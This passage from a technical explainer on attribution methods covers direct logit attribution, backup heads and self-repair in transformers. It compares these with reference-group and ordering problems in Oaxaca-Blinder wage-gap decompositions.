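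These results come from one head in one small model, on four prompts the researchers chose because they were misleading, so they don't show how common erasure is. They are still a reason to distrust high direct credits for early heads. Dao and colleagues note that earlier studies had reported such credits.

### When a direct credit has the wrong sign

K cancels W exactly, so W's credit is too large but not opposite in sign to its real effect. For the sign to be wrong, later components have to overcorrect. Suppose they respond to component $i$ by writing $-g$ times its vector. With the scale held fixed, the component's net contribution to the logit is

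$$(1 - g)\,\frac{w_y \cdot c_i}{\rho(x)} = (1 - g)\,\mathrm{DLA}_i(y).$$

If $g$ is 0, direct logit attribution is right. If $g$ is 1, the component contributes nothing. If $g$ is above 1, a component with positive credit lowers the logit. If $g$ is negative, later components amplify the vector, so the credit is too small.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* discusses this problem because its method relies on direct credits. To find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text, the method takes each head's direct contribution from the passage containing the answer and subtracts a length-adjusted contribution from the rest of the text. The paper lists three sources of error: the normalization scale, later heads that amplify or cancel a vector, and vectors that become useful only after a later MLP layer transforms them. It argues that a learned linear correction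 could handle the scale and the later heads, but not the MLP layers. It could handle the later heads only if their attention patterns stay fixed, because those patterns don't depend linearly on the residual stream.

The researchers tried such a correction on Gemma-3-27B using a tuned lens, which is a set of linear maps, one per layer, trained to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that layer. The highest-scoring heads were still mostly in layers 35 to 60, though two were in layer 11. Activation patching agreed much less with the direct scores. The two methods' top ten heads had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

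In Gemma-3-12B, several of the heads with high direct scores were in layer 0, and patching didn't identify them. The paper suggests that later layers may change or cancel what these heads write, or that other heads may compensate when one is missing. Compensation doesn't fit this test very well, because the researchers restored one head at a time in a corrupted run, and restoring any one of several interchangeable heads should have a visible effect. Erasure, or heads that work only in combination, would fit better.

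Credits that are unreliable for single heads can still produce a useful list of heads. When the researchers ablated the top 50 heads of Qwen3-8B together, the model's score for overlap with the right answer fell from 0.401 to 0. Ablating 50 random heads left the score close to its original level.

### Backup heads

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair, and the best-known example comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. After removing the name-mover heads, Wang and colleagues found that other heads began to supply the right name, and they labelled eight of these heads as backups.

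*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how credit shifts between components when some are removed. On 96 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a margin of 2.57 logits. Zeroing the outputs of the three main name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28. The table shows the direct credits before and after the removal, calculated with each run's own normalization scale. MLP layers and the embedding account for the rest of the margin.

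| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight labelled backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

When the name movers were removed, the backups roughly tripled their contribution, but the other heads offset slightly more of the loss than the backups did. As a group, those other heads had been lowering the margin, and they stopped doing so after the removal. Head 10.7, which writes against the correct name, is an obvious candidate for the weakened opposition. So the compensation came partly from replacement and partly from weaker opposition.

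Removing the backups alone reduced the margin by 0.30 logits. The researchers also removed the two groups together, eleven heads in all. This reduced the margin by 1.30 logits, 1.9 times the 0.67 obtained by adding up the heads' separate effects. The excess is an interaction of the kind defined in "Why the order in which components are added changes their credit". For a random set of the same size, the effects were roughly additive. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original margin remained.

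The name movers therefore have a direct credit of 2.52 logits and a total effect of 0.28. Both figures are correct, because in the ordinary run these heads wrote most of the difference between the two names in the final stream, but the model could do nearly as well without them. Direct credit helps explain how the model produced its answer, while total effect shows whether deleting these heads would disable the behaviour.

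In a further experiment, the researchers removed the name movers and kept the eight backups from responding by holding them at their outputs from the intact run. This caused a loss of another 0.57 logits. When they instead held fixed the eight heads that a gradient method ranked highest, none of which was a labelled backup, the loss was 1.36 logits. This is further evidence that the labelled backups account for only part of the compensation.

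### Finding a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$, here the three name movers. It scores head $u$ by how much its effect grows:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_y p(y)\,(v_y - \bar{v})^2.$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the list of logit changes from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the same list when $S$ is already missing. The size of a list, $\mathcal{E}$, is its variance over tokens, averaged over prompts. The token weights $p(y)$ are the intact model's probabilities, and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted mean, so a change that moves all logits equally has size zero.

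The recovery scores given in "Choosing what a component is compared with" are the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. With zero ablation, the growth score reached 0.941, while the best attribution score from the intact model, a gradient method, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave 0.758, because this also ranks heads that were already important highly. The top eight heads by growth score included four of the eight backups, and the top twenty usually included six.

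The result depended on which heads the researchers removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that did similar damage, changed the output by a similar amount and were at a similar depth. Removing each of the 16 best matches gave an average of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

The backup labels came from experiments that removed the name movers, so they could favour a method that also removes them. The researchers therefore made a second list using only attention patterns, weights and direct credits from the intact model. It contained five heads that looked like name movers but contributed little, three of which were among the original eight. On this list, the growth score reached 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

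The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small, covering four types of head, the growth score's average rank correlation with the amount of repair each head carried was only 0.12. The researchers also tested eight other models on repeated sequences, removing the main induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier, together with ten more heads chosen by each score. The growth score's large advantage in finding GPT-2's backups did not carry over to this test. Averaged over model families, its choices did 6.7 times as much damage as random ones, while those of a gradient score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much.

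### Why a score from the intact model can miss a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that some backups are invisible in the intact model. It constructs a model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$. Both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. Let $q$ be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are missing, and let the logits be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

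where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the change in the logits that the task needs.

In the intact model, $q$ is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ does. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to its activation, $(1 - q)\,w$, is zero. The irrelevant component $n$ doesn't appear in the formula, so its ablation effect and gradient are also zero. A score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same value. After the main components are removed, $q$ is 0 and the bracket equals $a_b$. The backup $b$ then supplies all of $w$, while $n$ still has no effect.

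Shapley values avoid this problem because they include cases where the main components are missing. If we treat the main components as one player, the bracket is 1 with that player, with $b$, or with both, so each gets 0.5 credit and $n$ gets zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same split, because the gradient $1 - q$ averages 0.5 along the line. Both methods distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component, but they give the backup, which had no effect on the answer, as much credit as the main components that produced it.

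The proof covers only scores that consider each component separately, so comparing components with one another can still help find backups in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, a ranking of heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers recovered the backups with a score of 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. The backups also aren't fully dormant, since they have a combined direct credit of 0.57 in the ordinary run.

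### Redundant components in small trained models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied redundancy in transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. An answer counted as correct only if every number was in the right place.

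Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, then compared this ranking with the drop in accuracy from ablating each one. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and one of the ten sorting models had a correlation of −0.18. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave similar results, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

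Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation, and "hidden heroes" if they rank much lower. Among the attention heads in the sorting models, most bloats were in layer 1 and most heroes were in layer 3. Ablating the bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

The ratio between these numbers is 14, but it overstates the interaction because it compares the loss from ablating a group with the average loss from ablating one member. The sorting models had about 3.5 bloats each among their attention heads. If those are the components Ye ablated together, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, about a quarter of the joint loss. The excess varied greatly between models. In one model, ablating the bloats one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of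 9 points, and ablating them together reduced it by 14. In another, ablating them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

Some of the excess may come from the accuracy measure. Several ablations could each reduce the right answer's lead without changing the model's answer, but change it when combined, even if their effects on the logits are additive. The experiment also doesn't test gradient times input, because Ye's score measures how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, not to its output.

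In the sorting models, joint ablation suggests that the bloats matter as a group, contrary to Ye's conclusion that gradients overvalue them. Removing the top two bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the top two heroes. The bloats had high gradient scores but looked unimportant when ablated one at a time. For reversal, the heroes were more important, with a drop of 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the bloats. Single ablation is therefore a poor standard for judging other methods when components are redundant.

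### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Researchers disagree about why self-repair happens. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to LayerNorm rescaling and part to a small number of late MLP neurons. These neurons counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed.

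Ahmad and colleagues argue that this second effect is the general explanation. In their view, a component that seems to step in after an ablation was already responding to the ablated component in proportion to its output. An ordinary ablation tests only one replacement value, so it can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

Researchers gave four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, factual statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Swapping the core's activations between paired statements removed 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

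If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$ the difference. The researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the neuron's own value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. Any replacement value $v$ therefore corresponds to the dose $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$.

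For example, suppose the activation is 3 on one statement and 1 on its partner. Then $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so replacing the activation with zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap. If the partner's activation is −1 instead, $m$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is −4, so the same replacement is a dose of only −0.5. The strength of zero ablation can therefore differ on every prompt. Mean ablation has a dose near 0 on average, but it can also be very strong when the two activations in a pair are close.

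At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict. They worked with directions, fixed vectors that a neuron or part of an attention head writes in varying amounts. A direction's contribution, $E_r$, is the margin lost when its activation is replaced with its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose. They propose that between doses of −1 and 1 this follows a straight line:

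$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The intercept, $\mathrm{own}_r$, is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope, $\gamma_r$, measures how the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B had an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so its fitted contribution was −2.95 logits in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap. The neuron opposed the verdict throughout, but less as the core's signal weakened. This could look like compensation to a researcher who measured only the intact model and the full swap.

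Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That proportion may not hold for the rest of the model, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

The count of 68 also did not require directions to pass a test of linearity. The researchers tested linearity separately by fitting lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then using them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curves through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, so the response is smooth and close to linear, but not exactly. It levels off beyond a full swap.

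*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides independent evidence that the backups respond gradually. Reducing the name movers' outputs by 25, 50, 75 and 100% raised the average length of the backups' outputs by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0%, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on indirect object identification, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. This fits the earlier finding that much of the compensation came from heads other than the labelled backups.

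A negative slope means that a head contributes more when the core's signal is weaker, but the head may still help in the intact model. The term "counterweight" therefore doesn't suit all seven heads. It fits head 10.7, which pushes against the right name. The backups have a positive combined credit in the ordinary run, so they are better described as heads that help less while the name movers are working.

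The two papers also seem to disagree about head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical backup, because its direct credit rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the three name movers are deleted. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012, not reliably different from zero. But they swapped the outputs of two name movers instead of deleting all three, and measured total effects instead of direct credit. The head may respond mainly to the third name mover, or later components may offset its response.

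### How much of self-repair comes from rescaling

Normalization can cause self-repair even if the remaining components' outputs don't change. Suppose the toy model's A is really two heads that each write $(1.5, 0)$, so each has a fixed-scale credit of 0.3. If we remove one, the stream becomes $(1.5, 4)$, its length falls from 5 to 4.27, and the logit falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The logit falls by 0.25 instead of 0.3 because dividing by the smaller length offsets about a sixth of the expected drop. The error formula in "Holding the normalization scale fixed" gives the same difference.

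Ahmad and colleagues estimated how much this mattered in their experiments. If the swap changed only the final scale, a direction's contribution would go from $E_r^0$ to $g E_r^0$, where $g$ is the original scale divided by the new one. Rescaling could then account for a change of

$$(g - 1)\,E_r^0.$$

They calculated this for one neuron in each of three models, on 50 pairs of statements. It was at most 4.5% of the observed change, at a dose well beyond a full swap, and it had the wrong sign in half of the cases. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because $g$ is always positive, yet many of the directions changed sign at a high enough dose.

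*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested rescaling more directly by removing the name movers while holding every normalization scale in GPT-2 small at its original value. The backups' effect still grew 81% as much, so rescaling could account for about 19% of the growth. Holding the scales fixed also made the backups easier to find, raising the recovery score from 0.941 to 0.983, because it reduced the growth in other heads' effects even more.

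| | Ahmad and colleagues | *Conditional Co-Ablation* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | True or false statements | Indirect object identification |
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-2 small |
| Intervention | Core neurons swapped toward the partner's value | Three heads replaced with zeros |
| Scales examined | Final normalization | Every normalization |
| Quantity | Change in one neuron's contribution per model | Growth in the squared effect of eight heads |
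| Due to rescaling | At most 4.5% | About 19% |

The two percentages don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in almost every way. The most important difference is probably the type of intervention. Deleting a large vector usually shortens the stream, whereas a swap puts another vector in its place, so the stream may keep its length or even grow. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate doesn't apply to deletion, so it isn't evidence against Rushing and Nanda's claim that rescaling explains part of the self-repair seen in ordinary ablations. The 19% is also hard to interpret as a share of the repair, because it refers to squared effects. If the backups had almost no effect in the intact model, a 19% fall in the squared effect would mean only a 10% fall in the effect itself.

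Neither percentage is the share of all self-repair that comes from rescaling. For indirect object identification, a researcher could estimate that share by removing the name movers while holding every scale fixed, then measuring how far the margin falls. The margin falls by 0.28 logits when the scales are free to change, so any further drop would be the loss that rescaling had offset.

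## The same dispute in the economics of wage gaps

Economists studying wage gaps have argued for decades about the same questions of comparison, fixed quantities and order. To explain why one group earns more than another, they divide the gap between the groups' average wages into contributions. The contributions also add up exactly, but economists still disagree about what they mean.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa described one version of the method in 1955, and Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced theirs to labour economics in 1973. Many papers now combine the three names, but Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two approaches overlap only in special circumstances.

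### Two formulas for one gap

Suppose group H earns more on average than group K. The economist fits a separate linear regression for each group to predict wages from characteristics such as education and experience. For group $g$, let $\mu_g$ be the list of average characteristics, $\beta_g$ the coefficients (how much pay rises with one more unit of each characteristic) and $\alpha_g$ the intercept. The group's average wage is then exactly $\alpha_g + \mu_g \cdot \beta_g$, and the gap $\Delta$ between the groups can be split in two ways:

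$$\Delta = \underbrace{(\mu_H - \mu_K) \cdot \beta_H}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_H - \alpha_K) + \mu_K \cdot (\beta_H - \beta_K)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

$$\Delta = \underbrace{(\mu_H - \mu_K) \cdot \beta_K}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_H - \alpha_K) + \mu_H \cdot (\beta_H - \beta_K)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

The explained part is due to differences in characteristics, and the unexplained part is due to differences in how employers reward them. The reference group is the group whose coefficients weight the differences in characteristics, which is H in the first formula and K in the second.

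IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* gives an example. Employers pay men 2 dollars for each year of education and women 1 dollar. The average man has 14 years of education and the average woman has 12, so men earn 28 dollars, women earn 12, and the gap is 16.

| Reference group | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 × (14 − 12) = 4 | (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 |
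| Women | 1 × (14 − 12) = 2 | (2 − 1) × 14 = 14 |

(The article attaches the labels the other way round, so it's worth checking which coefficients a study used.)

Economists call this the index number problem. It is the order problem from "Why the order in which components are added changes their credit", with characteristics and coefficients in place of components A and B. The women's average pay is 12 dollars. If we raise their education first, their pay goes up by 2 dollars, and switching to men's coefficients then adds 14. If we switch the coefficients first, their pay goes up by 12 dollars, and the extra education then adds 4. Either change adds 2 dollars more when it comes second, because it then includes the interaction, $(14 - 12) \times (2 - 1)$.

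### Whether there is a right reference group

Giesecke and Jann (2024) point out in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* that the two formulas measure different things. With men as the reference group, the unexplained part is how much more women would earn if employers paid them like men, and with women as the reference group, it is how much less men would earn if paid like women. The standard survey of the field, *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010), concludes that "there will be no right answer" and that the researcher has to choose a meaningful comparison.

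The choice of coefficients can greatly affect the conclusion. In American data for 2000, Fortin and colleagues found that men earned 0.233 log points more than women, or about 26%. With men's coefficients, characteristics explained 0.197 of this, mostly because men had more work experience. The remaining 0.036 wasn't statistically significant, so a reader might conclude there was little evidence of discrimination. With women's coefficients, the unexplained part was larger and statistically significant.

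One remedy is to use a third set of coefficients, meant to represent pay without discrimination. Giesecke and Jann compared several proposals on German data from 2015, using education and full-time work experience to explain a gap of 0.205 log points.

| Coefficients | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.090 | 0.115 |
| Women's | 0.074 | 0.131 |
| Average of men's and women's | 0.082 | 0.123 |
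| One regression for everyone, ignoring gender | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| One regression for everyone, with a term for gender | 0.082 | 0.123 |

A single regression for everyone seems neutral, but if it ignores gender, it explains more of the gap than either group's own coefficients do. This is omitted-variable bias. Suppose that women earn $\delta$ more than men with the same experience (so $\delta$ is negative if they earn less), and that the true return to experience is $\beta$ for both. If $X$ is experience and $G$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, the regression that ignores gender estimates the return as

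$$\beta^* = \beta + \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

When women have less experience on average and also earn less for other reasons, both $\delta$ and the covariance are negative, so the estimate is too high. Part of the pay difference between men and women counts as a return to experience. Adding a term for gender removes this bias but, as Fortin and colleagues note, assumes that a single term captures every way group membership affects pay.

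Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, use a reference wage that varies with a person's characteristics. It extends a proposal by David Neumark from 1988. If $w(x)$ is the share of men among people with characteristics $x$, the reference wage is

$$Y^*(x) = w(x)\,Y_{\text{men}}(x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\,Y_{\text{women}}(x),$$

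which is the average wage of everyone with those characteristics. This avoids having to guess what men would earn in jobs that only women hold. But Flachaire and Picard warn that the result is very sensitive to irrelevant variables, and the formula shows why. If we added a variable that predicted gender perfectly but had nothing to do with pay, $w(x)$ would be 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. Everyone's reference wage would then equal their own group's wage, and the unexplained part would disappear.

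Another remedy is to report the interaction as a third term. From the women's side, the German gap then splits into 0.074 for characteristics, 0.115 for coefficients and 0.017 for the interaction. Giesecke and Jann interpret a positive interaction as a double disadvantage, because women have less of the characteristics for which employers also pay them less. But from the men's side, the terms are 0.090, 0.131 and −0.017. Separating the interaction makes it visible, but its sign still depends on which group we start from.

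The simplest compromise is to average the two answers, which is the same as averaging the two sets of coefficients. Cordelia Reimers proposed this in 1983, and according to Giesecke and Jann it is formally equivalent to Kitagawa's approach. The average is also the Shapley value for two players. In the dollar example, it assigns 3 to characteristics and 13 to coefficients.

### When the reference group changes the sign

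Averaging is easier to defend if the two answers differ only in size. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied how often they differ in sign. They used intensive-care records to decompose the difference between men's and women's death rates in hospital by age, type of unit and four measurements from admission: heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output.

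From 3,429 patients with complete records, they made 139 subsets, such as patients in one age band or with a high temperature. For each subset they calculated the decomposition with men and then with women as the reference group. They did this with linear regression and four other models, including TabPFN, a transformer with 25 million parameters that makes predictions from tables of data. The table counts the subsets in which the explained or unexplained part changed sign.

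| Model | Any sign flip | Significant at 5% | Significant at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 | 6 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 | 3 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 | 5 |

With TabPFN, more than half of the subsets had a flip. Significant flips are much rarer, even though the definition of significance is lenient. Only one of the two estimates has to differ significantly from zero, so a clear positive result paired with a negative one that could easily be noise counts as a significant flip. The subsets also aren't independent, since 100 of the 139 are random samples of the same patients. The counts show that flips happen in ordinary data, but we can't use them to estimate how often to expect one in a new study.

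Quintero and colleagues examine in detail a subset of 816 patients whose heart rate was between the middle and the top quarter of the range. In this subset, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's.

| Reference group | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.021 (standard error 0.007) | 0.014 (0.025) |
| Men | −0.007 (0.011) | 0.042 (0.025) |

With women as the reference group, men's condition on admission helps to explain why more of them died, so a hospital might look into what happened to them before they arrived. With men as the reference group, the same characteristics appear to have protected men slightly or made no difference, so the hospital might look at their care instead.

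About half of the disagreement comes from age. The men were 3.9 years older on average. In the published coefficients, each additional year of age raised the predicted death rate by 0.39 percentage points among women but made almost no difference among men. Age therefore adds about 0.015 to the explained part under women's coefficients and almost nothing under men's. Temperature accounts for roughly another third of the disagreement, because higher temperatures went with slightly more deaths among women and fewer among men.

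Some of this reversal may be noise, since it would be surprising if age had no effect on whether men survive intensive care. The total gap of 3.5 points wasn't statistically significant. The explained part changed sign only with linear and logistic regression. With the other three models, it was positive for both reference groups (0.012 and 0.023 for TabPFN).

To show that noise isn't necessary, Quintero and colleagues built an example in which the averages and coefficients are known exactly. Group H has an average body mass index of 25 and group K has 27. Blood pressure is $110.4 + 1.0 \times \text{BMI}$ in group H and $100 + 1.4 \times \text{BMI}$ in group K, so group H's average is 2.4 units lower. With H as the reference group, the unexplained part of this difference is −0.4, which suggests that something other than body mass, such as better care, helps keep group H's blood pressure down.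 With K as the reference group, the unexplained part is +0.4, which suggests that something other than body mass pushes group H's blood pressure up.

They also prove that if all coefficients within a fixed range are equally likely, the explained part changes sign in half of all cases, and the unexplained part does so in a proportion that approaches half as the number of characteristics grows. These high proportions mainly reflect the assumption that the two groups' coefficients are unrelated. In reality, a risk factor for men is usually a risk factor for women too. Quintero and colleagues give the same reason for why, with linear regression, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

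More flexible models don't always produce more flips. In American census data on earnings, linear regression had flips in 35 of 217 comparisons, 11 of them significant at 5%, while a model made of decision trees had flips in 29. But flexible methods can have other problems. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) found that two standard ways of breaking a model into additive parts can count a difference in characteristics as a difference in how those characteristics are rewarded.

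The 2026 paper argues against averaging because it hides disagreements of this kind. In the heart-rate example, the average of 0.021 and −0.007 is 0.007. A study with answers of 0.008 and 0.006 would have the same average, even though characteristics would widen the gap whichever group was the reference. Pooled coefficients don't avoid the problem, since someone has to choose how to pool them. Quintero and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting both directions. They cite eight published studies that reported only one direction and didn't explain why.

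This is good advice, and it takes almost no extra work, because the same two regressions supply both answers. The average can still be reported as well, but their argument shows that it isn't enough by itself, and the same is true of Shapley values for components.

### The omitted category

Economists often want to divide the explained and unexplained parts further among individual characteristics. The division of the unexplained part depends on where each characteristic's scale starts.

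In the dollar example, with men as the reference group, we attribute all 12 unexplained dollars to education, because employers pay women 1 dollar less than men for each of their 12 years. If we instead count only years of education beyond the twelfth, the average woman has none, so education's share of the unexplained part is $(2 - 1) \times 0 = 0$. Nobody's education or pay has changed, but the 12 dollars have moved to the intercepts, which are now the wages of a man (24 dollars) and a woman (12 dollars) with 12 years of education.

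The effect on real data can be just as large. When Giesecke and Jann measured education from the sample average instead of from zero, its share of the unexplained German gap fell from 0.052 to 0.0005.

We could agree to count years of education from zero, but a category such as industry has no natural zero, so the economist has to leave out one industry and measure the others relative to it. Fortin and colleagues divided the American workers into four industry groups. When they left out the group containing construction and transport, industry's contribution to the unexplained part was −0.092 and statistically significant. When they left out education and health, it was 0.014 and not significant. The difference in intercepts changed from 0.128 to 0.022, so the total unexplained part stayed at 0.036.

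IZA World of Labor suggests avoiding the problem by reporting one total for all industries instead of a figure for each. This works for the explained part, where industry's total was 0.017 whichever group was left out, but not for the unexplained part, where the total itself was −0.092 or 0.014 depending on the group left out.

The usual remedy is normalization, which is unrelated to LayerNorm. The economist adjusts the coefficients of all categories so that they add up to zero, which gives the same result as leaving out each category in turn and averaging. Giesecke and Jann did this for four levels of education. The difference in intercepts was −0.037, 0.233, 0.024 or 0.104, depending on which level was left out, and normalization gave the average, 0.081.

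Fortin and colleagues object that the normalized figures may have no simple meaning and may not be comparable between studies. They prefer a reference category that readers can understand, such as high-school graduates, even though the results then depend on that choice. Giesecke and Jann think weighting the categories by size is probably better than treating them equally, because merging two small categories then has little effect. But they accept that every normalization is somewhat arbitrary.

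A different approach avoids the problem by calculating the whole unexplained gap within each industry group. These gaps are 0.128, 0.022, 0.004 and 0.048, and they are the same whichever group Fortin and colleagues left out. They add up to the total only if we weight each by the share of women who work in that group. Construction, transport and the rest of that group then account for 31% of the unexplained gap, and services other than education and health for 58%.

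### Changing one characteristic at a time

The order of the characteristics doesn't affect the explained part of a linear decomposition, as long as one regression includes them all. But many outcomes aren't linear. A logit model, for example, predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and flattens out near 0 and 1, so the effect of one characteristic depends on the values of the others.

Fortin and colleagues describe two methods. The economist can change one characteristic and then change it back before changing the next, but the effects generally don't add up to the total. If the economist instead leaves each change in place, the effects add up but depend on the order of the changes. For example, if unions affect wages most in manufacturing, the decline of unions between 1980 and 2000 has a larger effect on inequality when calculated with the industry mix of 1980 than with that of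 2000.

*An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models* (Fairlie, 2006) examines why home computer ownership in 2000 was 30 percentage points higher among white Americans than Black Americans. The method pairs people from the two groups by their rank in predicted ownership, then replaces one characteristic at a time with the partner's value, leaving earlier replacements in place. When Fairlie reversed the order of replacement, the contribution of marital status and children fell from 0.029 to 0.018, while the total stayed the same.

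Giesecke and Jann give an example with a larger relative change. In Germany, 37% of men and 22% of women supervised other workers. Women had slightly more schooling, which should have narrowed the gap. They found that schooling contributed −0.008 to the gap when changed first and −0.002 when changed last.

Fairlie suggested trying several orders and, if the results vary too much, averaging over random ones. He returned to the problem in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition* (2017), after nearly a thousand studies had used the method. In the German example, averaging gives schooling a contribution of −0.005. Anthony Shorrocks had already proposed in 1999 to average over all orders, under the name "Shapley decomposition".

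Averaging over orders requires every combination of old and new values to make sense. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss this requirement for banks explaining why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Banks often replace one input at a time, so their results also depend on the order. But averaging may involve running a new model on old data that it can't read. Mei and Lin recommend treating such inputs as a single unit, but the bank then needs a further assumption to separate their effects.

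Economists can avoid choosing an order by replacing the nonlinear model with a linear one, but this may introduce a much larger error than the one it avoids. In one of Fairlie's earlier studies, white business owners had about seven times the assets of Black business owners. This difference accounted for 11% of the gap in business closures under a logit model and 114% under a linear model.

### Matching the terms with a transformer's

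The economists cited here don't discuss attention heads or MLP layers, so the comparison that follows is made for this text. Take one token and two runs of a model, and let $s_i = w_y \cdot c_i$ be the amount that component $i$ writes along the readout direction. With primes for the second run, the difference between the two logits is

$$\mathrm{logit} - \mathrm{logit}' = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i (s_i - s'_i) + \left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho'}\right)\sum_i s'_i.$$

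This is the wage decomposition with the first run as the reference group. The amounts written correspond to the characteristics, and $1/\rho$ corresponds to the coefficient, which here converts those amounts into logits. Direct logit attribution keeps only the first term, which is enough when the second run is an empty stream.

With any other second run, the second term can matter. Suppose the toy model's first run has its usual stream of $(3, 4)$ and logit of 0.6. In the second run, A writes $(2, 0)$ and B writes nothing, so the length is 2 and the logit is 1. The difference to explain is −0.4.

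| Scale used to value A's change | A wrote more | The scale changed |
|---|---|---|
| First run's, 5 | (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Second run's, 2 | (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 | −0.9 |

The normalization scale is always positive, so A's credit can change in size between the rows but not in sign. Regression coefficients can change sign, which is how the heart-rate example could reverse. An attribution graph is more like the regression because it also fixes the attention weights. An edge can add up routes through several heads, some positive and some negative, so different attention weights could reverse its sign.

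| Wage gap | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Two groups | The actual run and a baseline run |
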